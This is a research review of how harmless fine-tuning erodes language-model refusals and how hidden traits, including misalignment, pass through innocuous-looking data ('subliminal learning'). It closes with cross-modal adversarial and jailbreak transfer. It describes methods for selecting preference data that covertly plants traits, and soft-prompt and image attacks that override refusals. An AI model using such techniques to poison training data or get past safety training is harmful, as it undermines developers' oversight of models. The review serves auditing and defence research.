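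*When Style Breaks Safety* (Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on harmless examples in one style made it comply more often with harmful requests in the same style. Compliance rose by 39.4 points for poems and 28.0 points for lists. Training on lists weakened refusals the most overall, including refusals of requests in other styles, while training on varied styles weakened them the least. The format seems to become an incidental cue to help, because every training request in that format received a helpful answer. In the OLMo models, too, the phrasings that made harmful requests more successful were more common in the models' instruction data.

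Collections with varied formats, such as Dolly, weaken refusals too, so format can't be the whole explanation. Zhao and colleagues studied only features that people can identify. They caution that other features may produce no style a person would recognise. An auditor could not find such features by looking for repetitive formatting.

### Are a few unusual examples responsible?

Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* that fine-tuning a model on 100 unusual but harmless examples made its answers about three times as harmful as fine-tuning it on 100 random ones. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites earlier research in which examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tended to damage safety the most.

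Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even without such examples. Guo and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the 100 Alpaca examples that should have interfered least with its safety training. The model still answered 52.7% of harmful requests unsafely, compared with 76.2% after training on random examples. When they ranked the examples a second way, the figure was 66.7%. They describe the damage as comparable to that from random examples, but the drop from 76.2% to 52.7% is large enough to suggest that removing the worst examples would help somewhat.

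### Refusals that depend on the first few words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) offers an explanation that does not depend on particular examples. A language model writes one token at a time, each a word or part of a word, so the probability of a harmful response is a product:

P(response | request) = P(first tokens | request) × P(remaining tokens | request, first tokens)

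Safety training can make a model unlikely to answer harmful requests simply by teaching it to begin with a refusal. For example, if the model begins by helping with 1% of harmful requests, and continues 90% of the time once it has begun, it answers 0.9% of them. If fine-tuning on helpful answers raises the first probability to 50%, the model answers 45% of them, even though the second probability hasn't changed. Ordinary instruction data tend to raise the first probability because their answers usually begin by helping.

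The researchers compared safety-trained models with their base models and found that they differed mainly in the probabilities they gave to the first few tokens of harmful responses. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 on ordinary tasks while limiting how far the probabilities of the first five tokens could change. Training on summaries of conversations raised the share of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4% without the limit, but only to 3.2% with it. Training on database queries raised it to 15.4% without the limit and 3.2% with it. The model learned both tasks almost as well with the limit as without it.

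This is good evidence that the first tokens matter, but they do not explain why some models are so much more vulnerable than others. The safety training of another model, Gemma 1.1, was also concentrated in the first few tokens, yet none of the ordinary datasets raised its rate above 2.9%, even without the limit.

### Do the models forget what is harmful?

Cao and colleagues tested the forgetting explanation with probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. They trained a probe on each original model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. To measure how well the probe separated the two groups, they divided the difference between the groups' average scores by the spread of the scores.

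At the last token of the request, the probe kept at least 97% of its original separation in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. But at the last token before the answer begins, it kept a median of 38% in versions with weakened refusals and 87% in the others. Versions whose compliance had risen more kept less separation there (rank correlation −0.87).

So the models had mostly kept the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. Their internal state just before answering had changed, which fits the idea that refusals depend on how a response begins. The probe was less reliable on requests from unfamiliar sources. For those requests, in versions with weakened refusals, it kept a median of 84% of its separation at the end of the request. The probe also shows only that the information is present, and a model may not use it.

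Guo and colleagues looked for the cause by copying internal values from the original model into the fine-tuned one at the point where the answer begins. Copying the final layer's values restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because those values almost completely determine the first token, so copying them would restore most of the preference whatever caused the change earlier in the network.

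Other results are also evidence against forgetting. When Yong and Bach asked the reasoning models whether the same harmful requests were safe, the models labelled 95% to 99% of them unsafe. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that models that process sound can still detect harmful requests after they stop refusing them.

### Defences

If models still recognise harmful requests, a few safety examples might be enough to restore refusals. Guo and colleagues found that ten such examples reduced unsafe answers to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples, and that 50 were enough after training on 5,000. Yong and Bach included 50 examples of safety reasoning in a reasoning model's training data. The model then refused more than 95% of harmful requests and still reasoned well.

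Safety examples have not always worked so well. When Qi and colleagues added 500 of them to Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after fine-tuning was 19.7% instead of 31.8%, and adding 1,000 did not lower it further. Xiao and colleagues, who compared six defences on Llama 3.1 8B, found that the style of the safety examples can matter. The table shows the change in harmful compliance after fine-tuning, in percentage points, without any defence and with three of the six.

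| Fine-tuning data | No defence | Safety examples in mixed styles | Limit on changes to the first tokens | 50 safety examples in the data's own style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | +28.0 | −3.2 | +0.5 | −3.6 |
| Poems | +39.4 | +16.6 | +0.6 | −1.5 |
| Legal documents | +56.7 | +9.6 | −6.5 | −8.6 |
| Dolly | +41.6 | −3.7 | −2.2 | −4.5 |

Safety examples that matched the style of the training data helped most when that data had a single unusual style. With a varied dataset like Dolly, ordinary safety examples worked almost as well. Limiting changes to the first tokens also protected refusals, but the model often learned the intended style less well.

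### What a content filter misses

Developers often screen training data for harmful content, but existing tools do this imperfectly. Qi and colleagues tried three moderation tools on 100 openly harmful instructions, and none flagged more than 17. GPT-4 gave all 100 the highest harmfulness score, so a better detector can largely solve that problem. But no detector would find anything harmful in a list of healthy snacks. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes that harmless examples can evade toxicity detectors entirely. Preference data can also weaken a model's safeguards, as happened with training on Dolci, the post-training data for Olmo 3.

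A filter can instead score examples by their effect on a model. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) did this in *Follow the Gradient* for every example in Tülu 3's fine-tuning data. They calculated how each example would change a model's weights, compared that with the change that unsafe answers would cause, and removed the 20% of examples with the closest match. Models trained on the rest were harder to manipulate into answering harmful requests, and the success rate of an automated attack fell by up to 22%. Filtering with a language-model judge worked less well. The removed examples included failed attempts to use software tools and arithmetic problems told as stories, which a person looking for dangerous content would have no reason to flag.

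The attack success rate differs from the rate of compliance with plain requests, and 22% was the best result. Removing a fifth of a dataset is also a crude fix, although the models mostly kept their other abilities. *DataShield* (2026), which also scores examples by their effect inside a model, reports that on several tests, models trained on the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples were safer than before fine-tuning.

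Both methods need a model as well as the data. Developers can also check refusals after training, either by giving the model harmful requests or by using Cao and colleagues' probe. They read the probe just before the model would begin its answer, so they don't need to generate any answers. The probe can rank fine-tuned versions of one model by how much their refusals have weakened, but it does not measure how often a model complies with harmful requests, and its readings are not comparable between different models.

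## Can training data carry a signal that no reader would notice?

Someone who knew what to look for could have found a word like "goblin" or a numbered list in the training text. But a language model can also acquire a trait from text in which a person can see no sign of it. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported this in 2025, and *Nature* published the work in 2026. They called it subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through training data that never mentions the trait.

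### A preference hidden in numbers

The main experiment uses two copies of one model, a teacher and a student. The teacher receives a system prompt with the instruction to love owls, then continues lists of random numbers. A filter discards every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. The student, which has no such prompt, trains on the remaining replies. After training, it names the owl as its favourite animal much more often than it did before.

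Masud and Shefa (2026) repeated the experiment with pandas and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*. They trained two students on 7,500 replies from the teacher that favored pandas. The students gave "panda" average probabilities of 53% and 56% across 50 questions. Students trained on numbers from a neutral teacher stayed at about 17%, like the original model, so training on numbers does not by itself raise the probability of "panda".

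Cloud's group also transmitted misaligned behaviour this way, and used computer code and written reasoning as well as numbers. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, added seven more kinds of data, including lists of minerals and summaries of news stories. All of them transmitted animal preferences, but unevenly. For example, news summaries almost always passed on a preference for whales but never passed on one for giraffes.

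Hadley and Gultepe (2026) describe several of the original controls in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*. Shuffling the numbers within each reply destroyed the signal. Language models could not identify the trait from the data, even with hundreds or thousands of examples in their prompt. The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models.

Cloud's group proved a theorem that helps explain why the starting point matters. If teacher and student begin with the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. The idea is easiest to see with squared error. Let d be the small difference between the teacher's weights and the shared starting weights. The two models' outputs then differ by about Jd, where J describes how the output responds to each weight. A training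 step of size η changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJd, and the overlap of that change with d is

d · (ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖²

This is never negative, and it is zero only if the teacher's change has no effect on that output. This result does not depend on the content of the data.

The theorem does not establish how much of a trait the student will acquire over thousands of larger steps. It also compares weights, and a teacher that has its trait only from a system prompt has the same weights as the student. The theorem applies more directly to teachers that got their trait from fine-tuning, and those teachers can also pass it on.

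### A hidden signal in ordinary preference data

Model-written text is now common in training data, such as the GPT-4o mathematics problems in Tülu 3. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) reports effects similar to subliminal learning from data that no teacher model wrote, and these effects carried over to unrelated models. This suggests that the risk extends beyond developers who train on the outputs of their own earlier models, who would be the most exposed if subliminal learning always required a shared base model.

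Their method, logit-linear selection, picks examples from an existing preference dataset. It takes a system prompt s that describes some behaviour and measures how much that prompt strengthens a model's preference for the better response r⁺ over the worse response r⁻ to a request p:

score = [log P(r⁺ | p, s) − log P(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log P(r⁺ | p) − log P(r⁻ | p)]

Suppose the model normally gives the better response twice the probability of the worse one, and 2.02 times the probability with the owl prompt. The score is then log 1.01, or about 0.01, and nobody reading the two responses would connect them with owls.

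The researchers scored the pairs in Tulu 2.5, a standard preference dataset for training helpful assistants, and kept the top tenth. They removed examples related to the target behaviour and trained models on the rest with no system prompt. Shetty's lecture on the work, *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them* (2026), describes three kinds of target: mentioning a chosen animal, replying in a foreign language despite training only on English examples, and behaving like a despot. One trained model's answer to a question about household budgets included a warning about "the elephant in the bushes".

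Other groups have reproduced the effect. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, selected 25,000 of 740,000 Tulu 2.5 pairs to encourage either flattery or malice. Training on the selected pairs strengthened the intended trait more than training on random pairs did, both in the scoring model and in four unrelated models. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the method also worked on Tulu 2.5 but failed to pick out flattery-inducing subsets of another preference dataset, even after a search over training settings with 24 student models.

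### How tiny leanings add up

Aden-Ali and colleagues explain the effect with a simple approximation, which Syla and Li (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, a set of lecture notes, set out step by step. The log-probability of a response is roughly the product of two lists of numbers, one for the system prompt and one for the request and response together:

log P(r | p, s) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(p, r)

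Adding a system prompt therefore shifts the model in a direction v = φ(s) − φ(no prompt). Each preference pair also has a direction, ψ(p, r⁺) − ψ(p, r⁻), and the pair's score is the overlap between that direction and v. Training pushes the model roughly along the sum of the pairs' directions. Earlier measurements suggest that lists of about 10,000 numbers capture most of this structure in real models.

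Suppose each pair and the owl direction are arrows of length 1 in 10,000 dimensions. Two unrelated arrows of this kind typically overlap by 1/√10,000 = 0.01. By chance, about half of the pairs lean towards owls by 0.01 and half lean away by the same amount.

| 10,000 pairs chosen | Total lean towards owls | Length of everything else combined |
|---|---|---|
| At random | about 1, in either direction | about 100 |
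| Only those leaning towards owls | 100 | about 100 |

The rest of what the pairs contain points in unrelated directions and partly cancels, as the noise did in Goh's sum of weak pixel features. The owl component makes up 1% of each example, but when the selected examples are added together, it is as large as everything else combined.

Real examples are less random than this. Aden-Ali and colleagues expected preference data to work better than supervised fine-tuning data, because supervised fine-tuning examples tend to share a direction of their own, which can mask the hidden one. They also proved that, if the approximation holds, preference training on the selected pairs changes the model in a way that correlates with the effect of the system prompt, although this correlation does not guarantee a strong effect.

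In an unselected dataset, most of the leanings cancel out, so these experiments are better evidence of what someone could hide in ordinary data than of what models usually learn from it. But honest developers also select data, often by using a model to judge which responses are better, and that model's own leanings could accumulate in the same way, although the experiments did not test this.

### Is it an artefact of LoRA?

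Most studies of subliminal learning in open models train the student with LoRA, the cheap fine-tuning method mentioned earlier. LoRA adds to a weight matrix W₀ the product of two much thinner matrices:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

The rank r sets how thin LoRA's two matrices are, and α scales the change they make. For a weight matrix with 4,000 rows and columns, full fine-tuning trains 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 trains 64,000.

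Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that transmission was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks. A preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. Full fine-tuning produced no effect. The preference also depended heavily on the system prompt. When a student was trained at rank 8 with a prompt saying it was ChatGPT, it named wolves in 97.9% of answers under that prompt but in only 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt.

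*Subliminal learning happens at every rank* challenges the claim about LoRA. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate (the size of each training step) for all ranks. The reply reports that, with the rate tuned separately for each rank, low ranks acquired the trait from 10,000 examples. Higher ranks needed more examples, and full fine-tuning approached the LoRA results only as the dataset grew towards a million. Repeating the same 10,000 examples up to 40 times helped less than training twice on 25,800 different ones.

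A student model may need many examples to pick up a teacher's trait because only a few positions in the data carry much information about it. At these positions, teachers with different traits would write different next numbers, and new examples add more of them. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) similarly treats the student's task as recovering the teacher's hidden direction from noisy evidence.

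The reply shows that the effect can occur without LoRA, although LoRA makes it much easier to obtain. It barely addresses the effect's dependence on context. It also shows that testing a model by sampling its answers can miss a change that is already under way. In one run, the student almost never produced the word "cat" for the first thousand steps, while the probability it gave to that word was already rising steadily.

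### What the student learns

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) that the student mainly learns a single steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its internal activity. They defined the teacher's vector as the difference between its average activity with and without the trait prompt. During training, the student's activity moved in nearly the same direction as this vector.

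Further experiments tested whether this vector causes the effect. Adding it to a model with no trait prompt produced number data that transmitted the trait, while removing it from a prompted teacher produced data that transmitted almost none of it. In the finished student, undoing the change along the learned direction removed more than half of the trait. The account also predicts which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, the traits whose vectors most changed the original model's stated preference also tended to transfer best, and the four whose vectors had no effect did not transfer.

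On this account, a "love cats" vector has effects on meaning that many models would share, and accidental effects, such as on number choice, that are specific to one model. A student built from that same model can reproduce the accidental effects by learning the vector, and so also acquires the preference for cats, but a student built from a different model cannot. Preference pairs may transfer more widely because models that learned from similar text share many of the leanings found in ordinary language.

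Hadley and Gultepe studied where the accidental effects come from. If a cat-loving model wrote more nines because cats have nine lives, the signal would have a meaning that a clever reader could find. To test whether the signal depends on such associations, they added random noise to the weights of both teacher and student. Noise should weaken learned associations, but transmission became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as strong in Llama 3.1 8B. This suggests that meaningless quirks of the weights can carry the signal, though they may not carry all of it in an unaltered model. If they carry most of it, there is no reason to expect number lists from a lion-loving teacher to resemble those from a tiger-loving one.

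This fits Blank's explanation of the accidental effects, but other results conflict with the idea of a single vector. Hadley and Gultepe found the expected vector in students of teachers they had steered with a vector, but not in students of teachers given a system prompt. The results may differ partly because Hadley and Gultepe derived their vectors from requests like "Tell me about cats", while Blank and colleagues used the trait prompt itself. But that can't explain why the preference was not reliably passed on when Hadley and Gultepe trained only a steering vector on data from prompted teachers.

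Blank and colleagues mainly tested the single vector on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B, neither of which Hadley and Gultepe used. Results differ even for the same model. Hadley and Gultepe found almost complete transmission in Llama 3.1 8B, where Nief and colleagues saw none and Hu and colleagues saw very little. Hu and colleagues then got Llama models to acquire the preference by adding 16 random tokens to the student's system prompt, or by training only the numbers that represent each input token. A student's failure to learn a trait is therefore poor evidence that the data lack it.

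### Recovering the hidden prompt

Reading the data reveals a hidden signal only sometimes. *Subliminal learning across models* studies ordinary-looking text that transmits traits between model families. In a test reported in its discussion, Claude was told only that the data might be poisoned, and it identified the hidden trait in one of three datasets.

Hu and colleagues instead search for the system prompt that would make the data most probable. In theory, no prompt fits a large enough unfiltered dataset better than the one that generated it. Their method, SALVE, keeps the model's weights fixed and trains a "soft prompt", a block of 128 numerical vectors that takes the place of a written prompt. SALVE then prompts the model to repeat its system prompt in words. The answer is often vague or wrong, so SALVE builds it one sentence at a time. In each of 12 rounds it tries 64 continuations,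 checks how well each resulting prompt predicts 256 training examples, and keeps the best four.

The tests of SALVE used number data from Qwen2.5-7B for four animals, with five runs each. SALVE identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. LARGO, an earlier method that also puts soft prompts into words, identified it in 17, and seven other approaches identified it in none. The recovered prompts closed about three quarters of the gap in prediction error between an empty prompt and the true one. SALVE also found traits in datasets that had failed to influence a student model.

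On the preference data that Hu and colleagues had selected for flattery or malice, at least one of three runs usually produced a prompt from which a language model could guess the trait. This was true even when the model under examination was not the one that had scored the data. On random preference data, the prompts were almost always generic. This is the most promising result for a dataset audit, because the method requires neither a guess about the trait nor a fine-tuned student. But the researchers knew that each dataset contained one strong signal. With a more varied dataset, a single prompt may capture only the most obvious effect. Prompts can also include invented content, such as a judgement about carbohydrates in one recovered from the flattery data.

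### Looking for what several datasets share

Egan and colleagues' method, STIFLE, requires several datasets from the same teacher. It fine-tunes a copy of the base model on each one and records the changes to the weights. A trait that affects everything the teacher writes should change the weights by a similar amount each time, while the skills needed for different tasks should vary. STIFLE therefore divides the average change by how much it varies:

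û ∝ S⁻¹Δ̄

Here Δ̄ is the average change and S describes its variation across datasets. Suppose three datasets move the model by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 along the trait direction, and by 2, 6 and 10 along a skill direction. The average is 6 for the skill and 1 for the trait. But dividing each average by its variance, which is 10.7 for the skill and 0.0067 for the trait, gives about 0.56 for the skill and 150 for the trait.

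In tests on Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers estimated the direction from nine datasets and applied it to a model trained on a tenth. Subtracting the right amount removed the animal preference without harming performance on the measured tasks. A much larger change along the same direction made the model mention the animal even in answers to unrelated questions, so an auditor can discover a trait without knowing it in advance. However, STIFLE always returns some direction, whether or not a hidden trait exists, and all the tests used the same small model and LoRA rank. It also works only after training, so an auditor can use it to vet a teacher's data before a larger run but still has to do the trial runs.

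Hadley and Gultepe tried a check that needs less computation because it involves no training. They calculated the average gradient, the change that the data would make to the model's internal activity if training could adjust it directly, and compared it with known vectors for different animals. For data from steered teachers, the gradient aligned best with the right animal's vector in Gemma and less clearly in Llama. For data from prompted teachers, they found no useful signal in either model. They also found nothing in the model's activity while it read the data. Even the successful comparisons relied on a list of candidate animals, which a real auditor would not have.

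### When the audited model is not the deployed one

Companies often compress a model before release by storing each weight with fewer bits. Masud and Shefa tested how this affects a hidden preference, using two 4-bit formats, HQQ and NF4. The table gives the probability of "panda" for their two panda-trained students and the average for the controls.

| Format | Panda-trained students | Controls |
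|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 53.1%, 55.8% | 17.3% |
| 4-bit HQQ | 60.9%, 66.9% | 16.9% |
| 4-bit NF4 | 27.9%, 29.5% | 18.1% |

Relative to the controls, HQQ raised the preference to about 1.3 times its original strength, while NF4 cut it to about 0.3. The rounding errors were almost the same size in both formats, so the difference must have come from how they were arranged. When Masud and Shefa shuffled HQQ's errors among nearby weights, the preference ranged from 0.2 to 1.6 times its original strength.

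Over 99% of the fine-tuning change to the weights survived in both formats. An auditor who measured only that change would have expected the behaviour to stay the same. Students that learned the preference for pandas from text that openly mentioned them were much more stable, perhaps partly because they trained for fewer steps. The study covers one model and one harmless preference, but it is a reason to repeat behavioural tests on the exact version people will use.

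### A relative of the non-robust feature

Wallace's network, which learned to classify digits from mislabelled pictures of clothing, already looked much like a case of subliminal learning. Hidden signals in text also resemble non-robust features. Both are sums of many weak patterns that a reader has no reason to notice, and both depend on the model being trained as well as the data. Hidden signals can be just as fragile, since shuffling a list of numbers or changing a system prompt can remove the effect.

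But a non-robust feature helps a classifier label the image that contains it. The owl signal gives the model no information about the numbers, and it changes the model's answers to unrelated questions that no one has altered. Non-robust features also often transfer between separately trained networks, whereas a signal in number lists usually depends on quirks that only copies of one model share, so an auditor may need that model to find it.

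## Do non-robust features carry over between text, images and sound?

Many current models handle more than one modality, meaning a kind of input or output such as text, images or sound. Findings from an audit of only the text in such a model's training data may or may not apply to the images and recordings, depending on what is supposed to carry over. Fragile features could arise separately in every modality. An altered input that fools one model could also fool others. A model could also learn something from text that changes how it handles images. Researchers have tested each possibility with different experiments, and the results differ.

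### Fragile features in text

Text classifiers can be as easy to fool as image classifiers. In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) trained BERT, a widely used language model, to sort film reviews by sentiment. An automated attack that replaced important words with similar ones, changing at most 15% of the words in a review, reduced the model's accuracy from 91.5% to 0.8%.

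They blamed non-robust features and tried to filter them out. Between BERT and the final classifier they added a layer that compresses what BERT has computed from a text X into a short description T. Training then minimises

−I(Y; T) + β · I(X; T)

where Y is the label and I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term rewards T for predicting the label, and the second penalises it for retaining anything else about the text.

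| Dataset | BERT, original text | BERT, swapped words | With filter, original text | With filter, swapped words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 91.5% | 0.8% | 91.5% | 52.2% |
| Single sentences | 93.2% | 25.3% | 93.3% | 37.6% |
| News stories | 94.5% | 9.1% | 94.2% | 68.6% |

BERT had evidently relied on fragile features that it could do without. But Ilyas and colleagues define a non-robust feature as one that also helps to predict the label, and removing these features hardly changed accuracy on the original texts. They may have been useless, or they may have duplicated what other features already provided. Relabelling experiments showed that non-robust features in images do help to predict the label, but Zhang's group did not run a version for text. The negation words in the inference datasets are better evidence, because researchers measured how well those words predict the label,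 and the words are easy to add to a sentence.

Adversarial examples that transfer between text classifiers also suggest that some non-robust features come from the data. *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (2021) reports that synonym swaps made to fool one classifier of Yelp reviews lowered the accuracy of others by more than random changes did. The effect was moderate, but it would not be expected if the swaps exploited only the quirks of one network.

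All these results depend on what counts as a small change, which is harder to define for text than for images. A pixel can become slightly brighter, but text changes by whole letters or words. Even a one-letter edit can reverse the meaning, as when "now worth seeing" becomes "not worth seeing", and a model should then change its answer. Limiting the number of edits doesn't solve this, and it treats texts of different lengths unequally, since a 15% limit allows 30 changes in a 200-word review but only three in a 20-word sentence. Allowing only synonyms comes closer to preserving meaning, but a person or program has to decide which words are synonyms, and that decision partly determines which features count as robust. Some researchers instead slightly change the list of numbers that represents each word inside the model. These changes can be arbitrarily small, but the resulting numbers usually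 don't match any real word.

### Fragile features in sound

A digital recording, like a digital photograph, is a list of numbers, so anyone can change it slightly. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) altered recordings so that DeepSpeech, a speech-to-text network, transcribed them as phrases they had chosen. They could also make it transcribe music as speech, or speech as silence.

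Listeners could easily hear the changes in early adversarial audio examples. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) solved this in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* by using auditory masking, in which a louder sound keeps people from noticing a quieter one. A study with human listeners confirmed that the changes were effectively imperceptible, yet the system still transcribed the chosen sentence every time. A sensible limit on changes to sound therefore depends on human hearing, because the same numerical change may be obvious in one part of a recording and inaudible in another.

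More recent models answer questions about videos using both the pictures and the soundtrack. *SOUNDBREAK* (Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) added the same disturbance to the soundtracks of many videos and left the pictures and questions unchanged. The accuracy of one model, VideoLLaMA2, fell from 95.6% to 3.9%. A weakness in one channel can therefore spoil answers that also draw on another. The result is weaker evidence of non-robust features, because the disturbance was large, with about four times the power of the original sound by the paper's signal-to-noise measure.

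Small changes can fool models in all three modalities. For images and some textual cues, there is also direct evidence that the fragile features are useful on ordinary inputs. None of these audio studies tested whether that is true for sound.

### Why altered text spreads and some altered images do not

In 2024, two research groups found that images altered to get vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, to answer harmful requests hardly worked on any model except the ones they were built against. Building an image against eight models at once did not help it work on others. This was surprising because adversarial images made for classifiers often work on other classifiers, and altered text that gets one language model to answer harmful requests often works on other language models.

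Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, explain the difference by where an attack takes place. An attack in data space changes the input itself. An attack in representation space changes the numbers that a model computes from the input. They begin with a network that turns an input x into internal values φ(x) and weights those values to get an output:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

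Suppose one network outputs w · φ(x), and a second computes the same function but stores its internal values as Q⁻¹φ(x), with weights Qᵀw. Any change to the input affects both outputs equally. But if an attacker adds the same δ directly to each network's internal values, the first output changes by w · δ and the second by w · (Qδ). For example, if w = (1, 0), δ = (1, 0) and Q is a quarter turn, the first output changes by 1 and the second doesn't change.

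When Q is a random rotation of H internal values, the average size of the effect on the second network is about √(2/(πH)) times the effect on the first. With 4,096 values, that ratio is about 1.2%, and the effect is equally likely to push the output the right way or the wrong way.

Real networks behaved much as this predicts. Gupta and colleagues trained ten copies of an image classifier from different random starting points. Changes to the pixels carried over between copies, while changes to the internal values mostly did not, except occasionally in the first layer. For language models they used soft prompts, as SALVE does. A soft prompt that made one model answer harmful requests rarely worked on an independently developed model, but it did work on other versions of the same model, made by fine-tuning a small Llama 3 on three ordinary datasets. The internal values of those versions pointed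 in nearly the same directions, with a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for unrelated models.

When altered text built against two vision-language models at a time was tested on 14 others, its success rate ranged from 0 to 100%, even for a single piece of text. The rate tended to be higher where the language model came from the same family. A model's vision component made little difference, which is unsurprising because the models received no image. The test therefore mainly measured transfer between their language models.

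Gupta and colleagues argue that pictures count as representation space for models of this kind. A vision encoder turns the picture into numbers, and a component called a projector converts them into a form the language model can take in. The language model therefore receives a picture as internal values, and different projectors arrange those values differently. As evidence, the researchers skipped the vision encoder and projector and altered the converted values directly. Those attacks did carry over to other models.

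This shows convincingly where the obstacle is, but the proof does not explain it. Pixels are input data for the whole model, so the proof implies that if two vision-language models computed the same function of the pixels, an altered picture would affect both equally, however they arranged their internal values. Altered pictures that fail to transfer must therefore exploit a difference between the models' functions. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks can differ by more than a rotation.

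Some altered images do work across models. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed images so that models would interpret them as different scenes, and succeeded 77.1% of the time on average across ten leading commercial models. A likely reason for the difference is that vision-language models interpret pictures in largely the same way, but nothing in their training makes the same pixel pattern override a refusal in each of them.

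### The same test with sound

Audio models can test this account because they also pass sound through an encoder before a language model receives it. Hussain and colleagues found that attacks transferred little between models. A disturbance made for VideoLLaMA2 overturned 10.3% of that model's correct answers, 4.6% of Qwen 2.5 Omni's and 3.6% of Qwen 3 Omni's. However, this was one of their weaker attacks, so there was little effect to transfer. For a much stronger attack, they measured only how far it shifted each encoder's output, and the shift was largest for the encoder it was made for.

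Torp, Niyigaba and Breuer (2026), in *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio*, studied systems built on CLAP, a family of public audio encoders that many developers reuse. They altered recordings using four public CLAP encoders, then tested the results on other systems. They also generated new sounds of the same kind as the original, such as a different dog's bark, that the public encoders misidentified. The table gives the share of correct classifications that each method turned into errors on a collection of everyday sounds.

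| System | Its audio encoder | Slightly altered recording | New sound of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 1 | A public CLAP encoder, unchanged | 71.2% | 88.0% |
| Pengi | Fine-tuned from a CLAP encoder | 49.8% | 86.2% |
| Audio Flamingo 2 | Same family, trained independently | 18.3% | 69.2% |

The slight alterations worked less well the more the encoders differed, which fits the idea that transfer requires similar internal representations. The newly generated sounds fit that idea less well, because they often worked even on an encoder that shared no weights with the public ones. Nothing limits how far these sounds may differ from the original recording, so they are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. They may exploit weaknesses in how this family of models recognises a kind of sound, and such a weakness would be closer to an incidental cue than to a non-robust feature.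 Some may also be poor examples of their kind, because two other audio models, rather than people, checked that a generated bark, for example, was still a bark, and only one of the models had to be confident.

In these studies, modality is a poor predictor of whether an attack will transfer. A better predictor is how similarly the models process the input, whether that similarity comes from a shared encoder, a shared language model or agreement about what a picture shows. None of the studies presented the same alteration in a second modality, which is usually impossible because, for example, a faint pattern of pixels has no equivalent in words.

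### From number lists to pictures

Training can transfer a trait from one modality to another even where an altered input cannot. In the subliminal learning experiments described earlier, a student model picked up its teacher's favourite animal from lists of numbers. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) asked in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* whether such a student would also treat pictures differently.

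They used Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes text and images. Teachers had system prompts telling them to love one of 35 things, including animals, colours, patterns and art styles. Each student trained on 100,000 number sequences and no images, and the part of the model that first processes images stayed fixed. The researchers then showed the students unrelated pictures, such as clouds, and measured how far the internal representation had moved towards the teacher's favourite:

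shift = (h_student − h_base) · d / ‖d‖²

Here h is a model's average representation of the unrelated pictures, and d is the difference between the original model's representations of, say, cat photographs and photographs of other animals. A shift of 100% would mean that the average representation of cloud pictures had moved towards cats by the full length of d.

The shift went in the expected direction for 53 of 56 students. It averaged 5.4% for animals and colours, 9.0% for art styles and 23.8% for patterns, and was close to zero for students of a teacher with no favourite. Students built from a second model, Molmo2, showed the same effect. Students also tended to name their teacher's favourite animal earlier in a series of photographs in which one animal gradually turned into another.

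Qwen3-VL is also the text encoder of Qwen-Image, which generates pictures from written prompts. Amjith and colleagues replaced the encoder with a student and changed nothing else. The table shows the change in the percentage of pictures containing the student's trait.

| Student's trait | Prompt | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | "My favorite cute creature." | +8.9 |
| Owl | "A creature of the night." | +7.9 |
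| Leopard | "A spotted animal." | +9.4 |
| Tiger | "A predator." | +4.2 |
| Colours | Nine prompts, such as "A rose." | +0.6 |
| Art styles | 16 scenes | +0.8 |

The animal prompts already make the animal in question a likely output, so the effect could be smaller on ordinary prompts. The result does not depend on LoRA, since in a separate comparison on one prompt, the share of cat pictures rose by 21.4 points for fully fine-tuned students and by 9.9 points for LoRA students.

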